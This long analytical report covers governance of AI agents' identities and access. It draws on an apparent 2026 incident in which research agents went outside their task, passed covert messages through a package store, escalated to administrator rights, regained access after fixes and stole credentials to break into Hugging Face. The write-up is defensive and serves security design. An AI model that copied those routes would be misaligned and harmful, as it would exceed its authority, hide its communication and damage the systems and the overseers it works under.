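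Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this exchange was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

### The comparison with production

OpenAI emphasises that the agents ran without the classifiers, system prompt and automatic review that surround its released models. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how often models compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. With production settings, the rate could fall to less than one per cent of the baseline. The report attributes this to ChatGPT's settings in one passage and to Codex's in another. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer over records of the incident, and the reviewer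 would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined.

These are preliminary results from the company's own tests. The report gives neither the number of runs nor the original rate, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the safeguards. OpenAI also knew by then what kind of behaviour to look for. The automatic reviewer read records of finished runs, so this test could not show how agents would have reacted to being blocked.

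OpenAI also could not have left every safeguard on, because its classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work itself as unsafe. It might have been able to keep the system prompt, since an instruction to stay within bounds need not prevent a model from attacking its assigned target. However, the prompt could also have changed the scores.

The research and production copies of Artifactory may also have differed in a more ordinary setting, anonymous access, which lets programs use the store without signing in. JFrog warns in its release notes, as summarised by The Hacker News, that attackers could combine several Artifactory flaws into a critical attack if this setting is on. It is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's timeline records agents using anonymous access on 8 and 9 July, which suggests that the setting was on in the research copy.

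But production is not always a good model. The servers that exposed Hugging Face's credentials were production servers, and the connector with excessive rights was also in production. Applying production rules to research helps only to the extent that the organisation has good production rules and follows them.

### Separate identities

If OpenAI had given every agent its own Artifactory credential, the May message board would still have worked, since agents only needed permission to save files where others could read them. The flaw of 26 June, which turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's, would probably have worked with an individual credential too.

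They would have made the investigation easier, because the log would have shown which agent wrote each note and which one created each administrator account. Staff could also have cut off one agent without interrupting every other workload that used the store, so acting on 27 June would have caused less disruption.

OpenAI carried out part of this experiment when it removed the shared credential on 6 July. Agents had internet access again within two days, so removing the credential was not enough. This is a poor test of separate identities, though, because OpenAI does not describe giving each agent its own credential. The agents could instead use anonymous access, which identifies them even less well than a shared credential does. OpenAI's repairs did have some effect. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous tokens valid for a year but failed to turn them into administrator rights. They regained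 those rights only on 13 July, through a different flaw.

At Hugging Face, a separate connector credential for each cluster would have limited the damage more directly, because stealing one would have opened only one cluster. The company would also have had to store the credentials separately. If they had all been in the object with the 136 keys, the agents would have obtained them all at once.

### Narrower permissions

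If the reader credential had allowed only reading, agents could not have saved the first notes. A strict rule against writing should also have prevented the messages they put in folder names in July. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents could also leave a message just by requesting a page with an invented name, because the store recorded the name. Narrower permissions for agents would therefore have blocked the early message board and probably slowed the later one.

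Artifactory's own permissions mattered more. A package store needs to contact only a limited number of package sites, but agents could make this one send requests to addresses all over the internet. A separate firewall that allowed only those sites would probably have blocked the route to Hugging Face in July, even though the flaws in Artifactory were still unknown. The firewall would have had to be beyond the agents' control, because by 19 July they could change parts of OpenAI's cloud network. It would not have affected the workloads that reached Hugging Face through the filtered web service in May.

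Narrower permissions at Hugging Face would have taken effect later in the attack. If the 14 exposed tokens had been read-only, agents could not have used them to upload the malicious dataset. That might only have delayed the agents, since they were also trying to open their own accounts. A connector with limited rights would have blocked the easiest route to administrator access on many clusters. But by then, agents already controlled at least one production machine and had read the other keys.

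### Shorter-lived credentials

Shorter lifetimes would have helped most with forgotten credentials. Agents found six usable Hugging Face tokens on the internet in May and another 14 in July. Neither company says how long these had been public, but if tokens had expired after a few days, the agents would have found fewer usable ones. This would have delayed the intrusion, and perhaps blocked it if every exposed token had expired.

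Inside Hugging Face, the agents moved too fast for ordinary credential expiry times to stop them. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours, so a credential that lasted a day would have been valid throughout. Delinea notes that one agent signed in to an internal database six minutes after taking full control of a machine. The agents could also request fresh tokens from the cluster, and a stolen signing key let them make their own.

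Replacing signing keys regularly could still have limited what happened later at OpenAI. Agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July, and it still worked six days later. Replacing it before then would have blocked that way back in. It would not have stopped the other agents that gained control of a machine on 19 July through a recently published Linux flaw.

### An earlier stop

Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the agents' behaviour in May. The research model was still in training then, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded it for exploring systems outside its task and for improvised communication with other agents. Serious cases of both became more common. Ending the runs in May, or removing the affected tasks, might have made the model less inclined to behave this way, in addition to closing a route to the internet.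 The effect on the model is uncertain, since OpenAI found similar behaviour in tasks that had nothing to do with Artifactory.

Stopping the agents on 27 June would have ended their administrator access after about a day instead of more than a week, provided that staff also removed the accounts the agents had created. It would probably have prevented the outage. Whether it would have protected Hugging Face depends on what OpenAI would have done before restarting, because the July intrusion used a different flaw, in a rebuilt copy of the store, and nothing the agents did on 8 July relied on access they had gained in June.

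Delinea reports that Hugging Face's detection software correctly connected the signs of the attack but failed to escalate them. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. A faster response would not have prevented the first theft of credentials, but it could have cut short two days of further access.

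OpenAI stopped once before the attack, from 5 to 7 July. It fixed the flaw it knew about before restarting, but the agents found another within about a day. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable, and the restart gives some support to that view. A longer stop could have blocked the whole July intrusion if OpenAI had waited to restart until it understood why agents were communicating and had closed the store's route to the internet. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know what the responders had learned on 27 June, so they had less reason to insist on either condition.

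## Whose identity an AI agent acts under, and who answers for it

Separate identities would have helped OpenAI's investigators tell one agent from another in July 2026, but the company would first have had to decide what kind of identity an agent should have. Some specialists treat an agent like any other software and give it a service account. Others would govern it like an employee with administrator rights. A third group thinks it differs too much from both and needs its own kind of identity.

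### The case for a service account

An agent is a running program. Organisations already know how to identify programs, issue them credentials and revoke their access, and a platform can do all this for thousands of programs without involving the personnel department. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, takes this view and treats agents as workloads with delegated authority, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026). The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends distinct identities for agents, but also recommends that companies extend their existing identity systems rather than replace them.

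Darapaneni and colleagues object that agents with service accounts inherit those accounts' worst features. Developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration files and grant standing permissions that nobody reviews. Supporters can fairly reply that these are bad habits, which an organisation could correct for all its software at once.

The objection that an agent chooses its own actions is harder to answer. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) points out that code limits what an ordinary program does with its account, whereas the text an agent reads can change what the agent does. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a network rule that lets an agent reach a payments system but does not limit which payments the agent makes. An ordinary program's code would set the amount and the recipient, but an agent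 chooses them while it runs.

### The case for treating it like a privileged employee

People who compare agents to privileged employees start from what the agent can do. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent able to modify infrastructure is a highly privileged identity, and that organisations should approve it with the same scrutiny as a privileged user. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls for controls that are in several respects stricter than those on people, partly because an agent can take many steps, each authorised, that add up to an outcome nobody approved.

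Okta demonstrated how its tools for managing privileged users can govern an agent. A security analyst signed in with multifactor authentication and asked an agent to investigate a production server. The agent had no standing credentials. Okta's software issued it a short-lived certificate and created a temporary account on the server, which it removed at the end of the session. Getting from the analyst's browser to a working connection took 37 seconds. A policy on the server restricted the agent to read-only work. In testing, the model reliably refused to open the server's password file, but it agreed to analyse a program's memory after a few attempts, and the policy blocked it.

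This is one vendor's demonstration in its own laboratory, but it shows that a control designed for administrators can still work when an agent's judgement fails. The comparison with an employee is weaker on motives, because much of the management of people relies on their caring about their salary, their reputation and staying out of court. Agents also lack the personnel events that prompt many controls on people.

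### The case for a third kind of identity

Surapani and colleagues list four properties that separate agents from ordinary software. An agent decides which operations are relevant to its task. It may be one of several short-lived agents that work together and whose actions have lasting effects. What it can do depends on its tools, so its reach can grow without any change to the model. Its requests may pass through several other agents and services before they take effect.

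Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a sound identity system for agents by extending the one for people, and that designers should start from first principles. People have a stable body to check and a legal status, whereas a model's weights can run in many places at once and produce different outputs from the same input.

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lasting "actor identity" for an agent that stays the same when its accounts, credentials and running programs change. Only long-lived agents that sign in under their own name would get one. A program that exists for a single request can rely on the identity of the application that started it. The researchers' software so far conforms only partly to the design.

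Starting from first principles seems to go too far. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE, the workload identity framework described earlier, as ready for production use, and they find the largest gaps in delegation and governance. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new. An agent can sign in as software does, and its controls can be as strict as those on an administrator with the same access. But neither comparison settles whose authority the agent acts under, so that question needs a new answer.

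### Controls on an administrator and their counterparts

The table takes the usual controls on a human administrator, adds vetting and personal liability, and gives the nearest equivalent for an agent.

| Control on a human administrator | Counterpart for an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before hiring | Tests of the model before it receives access | No good counterpart |
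| Approval on joining | Registration, with someone accountable approving the purpose, tools and permissions | Well |
| Change on moving | New approval when the model, its instructions or its tools change | Partly, because no personnel event prompts it |
| Removal on leaving | An end date on which the platform revokes access | Well, if it also covers sub-agents |
| Multi-factor sign-in | A check of the running program, with proof that it holds a private key | No good counterpart |
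| Periodic access review | Review by the agent's owner | Well |
| Separation of duties | Approval by a person, or by a rule the agent cannot change | Partly, because another copy of the same model is not an independent check |
| Session logging under one name | Logs that name the agent and the person it acts for | Well, unless agents share a credential |
| Named manager | Accountable owner | Partly, because one owner may have thousands of agents |
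| Personal liability | None | No good counterpart |

Vetting assumes that a person's record is a fair guide to their future conduct. Developers can test a model in far more situations than any employer could arrange for a candidate, but the results predict later conduct less reliably. Someone may change the agent's instructions or tools after the test, and even if no one does, the test may miss a serious fault, as Anthropic's pre-release checks did.

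Multi-factor sign-in works because a thief who has stolen a password must also steal something separate, such as a phone. An agent has no phone, and a second secret stored beside the first adds little protection. Requiring the agent to prove that it holds a private key stops a thief from using a copied token on another machine. But Surapani and colleagues note that this proof does not show that the model is using the token for an authorised purpose.

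It seems better for a person to sign in once with a second factor and pass limited authority to the agent, as in Okta's demonstration, than to confirm every sign-in. NIST warns against relying on repeated confirmation because people who receive too many requests begin to approve them by reflex, according to @IT's Japanese news article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

Personal liability has no equivalent for an AI agent, which cannot be sued, fined or dismissed in any way that matters to it. The law places duties on organisations instead. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent" and assigns separate duties to the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it and the organisation that deploys the system. These may be three different companies. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April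 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. An organisation therefore has to decide which of its staff will answer for an agent.

### How a program obtains a verified identity

With SPIRE, SPIFFE's companion software, the backup agent in the earlier example would obtain its workload identity roughly as follows:

1. An administrator registers a name for the agent and lists the properties a program must have to use it, such as the software image it runs from.
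2. A small SPIRE component on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The backup agent starts and asks the component for an identity. It presents no password.
4. The component asks the operating system or the cluster about the program making the request, and compares the answer with the registered properties.
5. If they match, the component gives the agent a certificate signed by the central server. The certificate states the agent's name and expires soon, often within minutes.
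6. The agent presents the certificate to the database and proves that it holds the matching private key. The database checks the signature, name and expiry time, then decides what to allow.

This solves what Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, in which a program needs a credential to obtain one. They advise keeping the initial identity separate from permission to act, because otherwise the first certificate would give access to everything. That certificate should establish only which program is running, and another system should examine each request before granting permission.

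*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Kubernetes, the cluster software that Hugging Face uses. Each agent runs under its own service account and uses the cloud provider's workload identity instead of a fixed key, so the provider's logs can show which agent took an action. Under this design, an agent can have a service account and still have a separate identity.

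### How a token records the agent and the person

A workload identity establishes which program is calling but not who asked it to act. OAuth has an extension called token exchange that can add this. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to summarise some datasets:

1. The researcher signs in and authorises the task.
2. The agent, or a gateway in front of it, sends the researcher's token to an authorisation server together with proof of the agent's own identity.
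3. The server checks its policy and issues a new token with narrower permissions. A field called "sub" (subject) names the researcher, and one called "act" (actor) names the agent.
4. The agent presents this token to the storage service, which allows only what both the researcher and the agent may do.
5. The storage service logs both names.

If the researcher may read and delete datasets, and the agent may read datasets and start computing jobs, the agent can only read datasets in this session, because only that permission is common to both. The agent cannot use the researcher's right to delete datasets, and the researcher cannot use the agent to start jobs she has no right to start herself. The second restriction prevents what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

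Darapaneni and colleagues propose that the token also include the task, the permitted tools and network destinations, a budget and an expiry time. Ordinary OAuth permissions are much cruder. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a permission to send email that doesn't specify the recipients or purpose. Newer extensions can describe a single transaction in more detail, but there is no agreed way to turn an instruction such as "triage these tickets" into limits that a server can enforce.

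### Copies, sub-agents, borrowed logins and new checkpoints

If a researcher starts a thousand copies of one model, each with a different task, approving each copy as a company would approve an administrator might take longer than the tasks themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that lasting credentials are impractical for agents that software creates, clones and destroys so quickly. Giving all the copies one account would repeat OpenAI's mistake with its package store.

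Treating the copies as workloads works better. Someone approves the configuration once, and the platform issues each copy its own identity for the length of its task, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls task-level identity. The name on each certificate needs a run number or something similar, because copies with identical names would be hard to tell apart in the logs. If each copy is allowed to read a few hundred customer records, the copies together may still be able to read the whole database. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combined activity among the main unsolved problems, so whoever approves the configuration should consider what the whole group can reach.

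Unlike a human administrator, an AI agent can create its own helpers. It may pass only part of the original request to a sub-agent, which may then call a service with a credential that identifies the running program but not the person behind it. The service can verify the caller but not whether anyone authorised the action. Sub-agents also should not inherit permissions they don't need, such as permission to edit a file they were only asked to summarise.

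Some tokens let their holder add restrictions but not remove them. An agent could give its sub-agent a copy of such a token that works for only one service and for ten minutes. The owner would also need a way to cancel the sub-agent's authority when the parent agent stops. OAuth handles a single handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. This gap is the best evidence for a third kind of identity, since neither service accounts nor employee accounts were meant to record such a chain.

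Letting an agent use a researcher's own login seems simplest, and it identifies a person who can be held to account. But FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that nobody can tell from the log whether the employee acted herself, the agent followed her request, or the agent took an unexpected route. A researcher could therefore blame the agent for something she did herself.

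Such a login can also hide an attack. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a vendor's blog post, quotes May 2026 guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries. The agencies warn that when an agent with too many permissions acts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and investigators take longer to notice. According to @IT, NIST expects people to keep running agents on their own computers and suggests confining those agents to a hardened environment or a strict container. A delegated token would keep the researcher's name in the log without giving the agent all of her access.

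In the last case, a new checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) runs under an account that someone approved for an earlier one. This is a routine software update on the service-account view, but closer to a stranger using a colleague's badge on the employee view. Workload identity may not detect the change. If SPIRE checks the software image and the program loads its weights from a separate store, the new checkpoint will receive the same certificate as the old one.

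Wang and colleagues want an agent's identity to survive changes of this kind so that its history stays attached to it. They also insist that proving an identity confers no permissions, so an organisation can keep the record and still suspend the access. Surapani and colleagues list a change of model among the reasons to revoke an agent's authority, and would require new approval when the agent gains a tool. During training the weights change constantly, so nobody could approve every version. A workable rule might be to approve the whole training run, grant only permissions that would be safe even if the model turned out more capable or less cautious than expected, and require new approval before anyone uses a checkpoint elsewhere.

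### What the accountable owner must be able to do

Surapani and colleagues say the whole system exists so that a person can delegate a limited task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while it is running and contest the result. An agent's owner should likewise be able to explain why the agent exists, refuse it a permission, read its logs, suspend it and its sub-agents immediately, and retire it without losing the records. Help Net Security adds that the organisation should be able to revoke permissions in real time rather than wait for a quarterly review.

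Many owners probably lack these powers. Zuplo cites a Kiteworks survey in which 60 per cent of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Both companies sell products in this area, so the exact figure deserves some caution. An owner who has to ask another team to stop the agent, and wait for a reply, does not really control it.

The person who starts a run usually knows most about its purpose and is the natural owner of the agent, with a deputy for nights and holidays. A mailing list is a poor owner because each member can assume that another will act. If the owner leaves, someone must take over before the account closes, or the agent should stop. Otherwise the organisation will end up with ownerless agent accounts, as it already has for ordinary software.

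An owner with ten thousand agents can't follow what each of them does, so it would be unreasonable to hold the owner responsible for every unexpected action. But the owner can answer for deciding to run the agents, setting their limits and responding to warnings. Owners of shared services need equally clear responsibilities, because no owner of a single run could have managed the risk from OpenAI's package store on their own.

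### What the inventory must record

An organisation can't assign owners to agents it doesn't know about. For each agent, or each group started from the same configuration, the inventory should record at least the following:

- model version, precise enough to identify the exact weights;
- purpose, so that a reviewer can judge whether a permission fits it;
- tools, including any right to start sub-agents;
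- environment, meaning where the agent may run and which networks it can reach from there;
- owner, with a deputy;
- end date, on which the platform withdraws access unless the owner renews it.

Surapani and colleagues would add the actions that need human approval, the agent's memory stores and the sources it retrieves information from. Text from any of those sources could influence what the agent does next. Nannini and colleagues, who write for companies subject to EU law, treat an inventory of external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the first compliance task. A research team might leave the entry for affected people blank because its exercise is fictional. In Anthropic's evaluations, filling in that entry would have prompted someone to ask whether the agent could be connected to a real company.

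Inventories miss agents that nobody registers. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents and warn that burdensome procedures encourage people to create them. A researcher who needs three signatures to run a ten-minute test will be tempted to use her own login. The software that launches research jobs could fill in most of the registration form and withhold the credential until the job has an owner and an end date. Registering would then take the researcher a few seconds and be easier than avoiding it.

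### Where NIST's work stands

By November 2026, NIST had published principles for agent identity but no detailed instructions. In a February concept paper, it asked how organisations should identify agents and give them authority. On 27 August, Fisher (2026) set out NIST's initial position in *Back to the Future*, a post written with Ryan Galluzzo. NIST calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. FedScoop reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre also outlined a demonstration of agent identity in a software development and operations environment that month.

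*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

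These principles draw on all three positions by giving the agent its own identity, applying the restraint expected of a privileged user and relying largely on existing software standards. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet satisfy every principle. Its final product will be a practice guide with worked examples, but the demonstration project was still described as "planned" in the summary of a conference session that Galluzzo was due to give on 10 November. The outlined demonstration concerns software development, so AI developers will probably have to work out for themselves how to treat a model whose weights are still changing.

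## Access reviews for agents: what to check and when

Once each agent has an owner and an inventory entry, the organisation can periodically review whether the agent still needs its access. Companies developed these access reviews for employees, and they need several changes to work for agents.

### How an ordinary review works

Suppose a company reviews its finance department's access every six months. The identity team exports a list of accounts and permissions and sends each manager the entries for their staff. One manager sees that a clerk can enter invoices, approve small payments and read the payroll. The clerk moved from payroll to purchasing in the spring, so the manager marks the payroll permission for removal and confirms the other two. The identity team removes the payroll permission and files the manager's answers for the auditors.

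Reviewing the clerk's permissions takes the manager only a few minutes because the clerk's job is stable, so what she did last month is a good guide to what she will need next month. The manager knows the job well enough to notice a permission that doesn't belong, and the list of permissions gives a fair picture of what the clerk can do.

### Why the same review misjudges an agent

A single new instruction can change an agent's job, and the agent may start using new tools as it works. A reviewer who asks what the job requires may therefore get an answer that applied only to the agent's last run. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

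The agent's owner can also tell a reviewer less than the clerk's manager can. She cannot follow thousands of copies, and some runs start and finish between reviews, so she may remember only a run's purpose by the time a reviewer asks about it.

Even for people, the list of permissions doesn't show everything they can reach. A clerk who can open a shared folder may find a password in it that opens something else. Most clerks never look, but the agents in the OpenAI incident searched for credentials and used them. Darapaneni and colleagues add that an agent can hold four kinds of authority: authority over data, and the right to draw inferences, use tools and take actions. They argue that ordinary access control covers only the data.

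Permissions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Auth0's *Agents can be useful or secure*, a vendor's blog post, gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack on an agent that could read files in two Microsoft storage services and send data to Microsoft domains. The agent had permission for every action it took, but the combination was "catastrophic". A manager reviewing each permission separately would probably have approved all three.

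### What the standards require for people and for software

PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. Its current version is 4.0.1, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), although the Council has begun work on a successor. PCI DSS requirement 7.2.4, which myctrl.tools reproduces, covers the accounts of staff and suppliers. The matching requirement for service accounts is 7.2.5.1, which WithPCI reproduces in *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*.

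US federal agencies follow a different catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). Its AC-2 control covers accounts, and AC-6 covers least privilege. NIST last revised the catalogue in August 2025, and its list of changes includes neither control. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE* reproduces AC-6(7), which covers reviewing privileges.

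| Rule | Accounts of people | Accounts of software |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS: how often | At least every six months | "Periodically", at an interval the company sets through a risk analysis |
| PCI DSS: what to check | Whether access suits the person's job function | Whether access suits the function the software performs |
| PCI DSS: sign-off | Management acknowledges that access remains appropriate | The same |
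| NIST AC-2: account review | The organisation chooses the interval | The same |
| NIST AC-6(7): privilege review | The organisation chooses the interval and the classes of user | The same, so it may leave software accounts out |

PCI DSS lets companies review software accounts less often than people's accounts. Guidance in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.x* (2023) suggests reviewing software accounts at least every six months, the same limit that applies to people's accounts, but this is not binding. A company that wants a longer interval has to identify what the review protects and from which threats, and justify its choice in writing. It must reconsider the analysis every 12 months and after any change that could affect the risk. It cannot use this kind of analysis to extend the six-month limit for people's accounts.

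A careful risk analysis could justify reviewing an agent's access more often than an employee's. The Council lists exposure to untrusted networks, a complex environment and sensitive data among the factors that raise risk, and many agents' work involves all three.

Under this split, an agent that borrows an employee's login would presumably fall under the six-month rule for people, while the same agent with its own service account would fall under the looser rule. Oddly, a company could then review an agent less often because it had identified the agent properly. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2025) similarly requires multifactor authentication for access to the systems that hold card data but exempts software accounts that perform automated functions.

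NIST's AC-2 control covers service accounts along with other types of account and leaves the review interval blank for all of them. Agencies fill in the blank themselves, and an organisation could enter one month for administrators and two years for service accounts without contradicting the wording. The revision history in the U.S. Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* (2025) shows that the department updated its entry for account reviews less than two months after its first draft.

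A low risk rating loosens the rules further. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* assigns the privilege review in AC-6(7) to systems rated moderate or high. An agency that rates a test environment as low-risk still has to review its accounts under AC-2, but the standard controls don't require it to check whether each privilege is still necessary. If the rating is wrong, the agency may never do the review that might have exposed the mistake.

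AC-2 also relies on personnel events. It requires organisations to notify account managers when users leave or transfer, and to align account management with the procedures for both. One clause does suit agents, because it requires notice when an account is no longer needed, whatever the reason, though somebody still has to recognise that the need has ended.

### An account with 30 permissions

Suppose a research team has an agent that cleans evaluation results and draws charts. Its service account holds 30 permissions, most of them copied from an older project. Last month the agent used seven of the 30. It read two storage folders, wrote to a third, queried a results database, started small computing jobs, downloaded software packages and posted to the team's chat channel.

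One of the 23 unused permissions lets the agent read the team's secrets store, where programs fetch passwords and keys. The store holds a dozen items, including an administrator token for the team's computing cluster. An engineer put the token there two years ago while moving data and forgot about it.

In a review of direct grants, the reviewer checks whether each of the 30 lines fits the job. None of them contains the word "administrator". The permission for the secrets store is labeled "read", which looks less risky than permission to write files or start jobs, and an agent that queries a database might well need a password, so the reviewer approves all 30 lines.

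A review of effective access traces each permission to everything it lets the agent reach. For example, a charting agent might be able to read a secrets store containing a token that controls every machine in the cluster. From those machines, the agent could reach other teams' data and the accounts their programs use. The reviewer concludes that the agent has a cluster administrator's access and refuses to approve its account until someone closes this route.

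The quickest remedy is to remove the permission, since the agent never used it. But removing unused permissions would not always solve the problem. If the agent had fetched a database password from the store every morning, the usage report would have shown the permission as active and apparently necessary. The team would then have to move the administrator token elsewhere or restrict the agent to the one password it needs.

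The permission to run computing jobs, one of the seven in regular use, deserves the same attention. If the jobs run under the cluster's service account instead of the agent's, the agent can use them to reach anything that account can reach. The usage report would not show this either.

The example is simple, but both companies in the July 2026 incident had large collections of secrets within an intruder's reach.

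A reviewer of effective access needs to see which secrets each store contains, preferably by name without their values, and which account each service runs under. Software can trace most of these routes to access, and it is necessary for reviewing more than a handful of agents. It will miss a password that someone pasted into a document, so an account with a clean result may still have more access than the software finds.

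### How often agents exceed their approved access

Good figures on this are scarce. One of the more detailed sources is *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026), an article for 1Password, which sells password and access management software. Between 26 May and 3 June 2026, 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff completed an online questionnaire prepared by the survey company KW Research. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development or engineering.

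According to the survey, agents reach unapproved data at 41 per cent of organisations, and reach roughly twice as much data as their organisations have approved. Seventy-one per cent of respondents said agents could access sensitive data, such as customer information or personnel records. Forty per cent of developers gave agents persistent access, which continues after the task ends. A third of the IT and security staff did not know how many agents or other non-human identities their company used, so those companies would struggle to list them all for review.

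These are employees' impressions, not measurements from system logs. Atwell concedes that people can only make a best guess about what agents are accessing. The 41 per cent is presumably the share of respondents who reported the problem, and some of them may work for the same employer.

It is also unclear whether "accessing" means that agents opened the data or only that they could. The article's chart compares what agents are allowed to access with what they can access in practice, and an agent that can read personnel files may never have opened one. A reviewer should remove any unapproved access in either case, but anyone using the survey to estimate how much harm agents have done needs to know which meaning applies.

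The breach figures have a similar weakness. Twenty-seven per cent of respondents said their company had suffered a security incident or breach because a non-human identity had too many privileges, as did 33 per cent of developers who use agents. Non-human identities include ordinary service accounts, so agents may not have caused those incidents.

1Password has a clear interest in the results. Atwell's article ends by promoting a 1Password product, and SecurityBrief US reported the figures alongside the launch of new 1Password tools for controlling agents' access. 1Password also uses the figure on persistent access to argue for buying its privileged-access software. However, the company published the sample, the dates and the wording of several questions. A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found similar gaps in visibility, controls on running agents and the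 ability to trace their actions. 1Password's survey is reasonable evidence that many technical staff think agents have too much access, but the exact proportions are less reliable.

### Events that should prompt a review

Access reviews scheduled only by date will often come too late. Agents left their first notes in OpenAI's package store on 12 May 2026 and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, 60 days later. A review every six months would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling between those dates. The two administrator accounts that agents created on 26 June existed for eight days before the store failed. A six-monthly review would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of falling in that period, and a monthly review would probably have missed it too.

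Changes to the agent or its surroundings are a better reason to start a review. A new model or checkpoint may use the same permissions differently, so the owner should check its test results and decide whether each permission is still acceptable. If one approval covers a whole training run, this review can wait until someone wants to use a checkpoint elsewhere. AC-2 includes an optional control for disabling the accounts of people who pose a significant risk, within a set time of discovering the risk. A similar control should apply to checkpoints that behave recklessly in testing.

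Switching off an agent's safeguards changes the risk even when its permissions stay the same. An account that was acceptable for an agent with an automatic reviewer and a production system prompt may be far too powerful for the same model without them. Anyone who asks to turn off a safeguard should have to list the credentials the agent will hold while it is off and justify each one. Most evaluations need few credentials, so it is often simplest to remove the rest before turning the safeguard off.

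When an agent gets a new tool, the reviewer needs to consider it together with the tools the agent already has. A web browser may be harmless for an agent that handles only public data, but it gives an agent that reads private files a way to send those files out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that broader tool access and more outside data sources expose agents to more kinds of attack.

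An agent's owner can easily miss a changed network route, because someone else often makes the change. For example, a network engineer might open a connection for one project that also lets an agent in another project reach the internet, and the owner's records would look the same. The network team therefore needs to be able to look up which agents a change affects, which is one reason to record each agent's environment in the inventory.

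An agent's account should close the day its experiment finishes, along with anything the agent created with it, including tokens, sub-agents' accounts and scheduled jobs. The software that launches research jobs can do much of this automatically.

AC-2 also has a control for disabling accounts after a set period of inactivity. For agents, it is better to measure inactivity for each permission than for the whole account. The charting agent used its account every day, so a check for dormant accounts would have found nothing wrong, even though 23 of its permissions had gone unused for a month. NIST makes an exception for accounts of last resort, which administrators use only when normal access fails, and organisations should not disable these automatically.

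These triggers work only if the systems that make the changes also start the review. Relying on researchers to report each new tool will fail when they are busy. If the launch software blocks a new tool until the owner approves it, nobody has to remember to report it. Regular reviews are still useful for catching changes that no system detected and small permissions that have built up.

### Access for one task at a time

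An organisation can avoid much of this work by giving agents less standing access to review. The usual name for the alternative is just-in-time access, and companies already use it for human administrators. Microsoft, for example, describes it among the ways to meet the access requirements of PCI DSS. For an agent, it could work as follows:

1. The agent starts with an identity but no permissions beyond the few that every task needs.
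2. When it needs something more, such as a particular dataset, it sends a request that names the resource, the action and the task.
3. A policy service outside the agent's control compares the request with the limits its owner has approved for that kind of task.
4. If the request is within those limits, the service issues a credential for that resource alone. If not, it asks a person.
5. The credential stops working when the task ends or its time runs out, whichever comes first.

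Surapani and colleagues would go further and check authority each time the agent uses a tool, rather than let a credential issued at the start of a task authorize every later action. This keeps the agent's actions within what it said it needed, but the policy service then has to decide thousands of requests per run.

The agent's own explanation of a request is weak evidence. A model that has misunderstood its task, or is following instructions hidden in a web page, may still give a sensible reason. 1Password's product for Claude treats every field of the agent's request as an untrusted claim. A person sees the requested items, can change or refuse them, and releases the approved ones to that agent session only. The approver should also see what each item leads to. A prompt that asks for permission to "read the secrets store" doesn't show this, and neither does the line in the charting agent's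 list.

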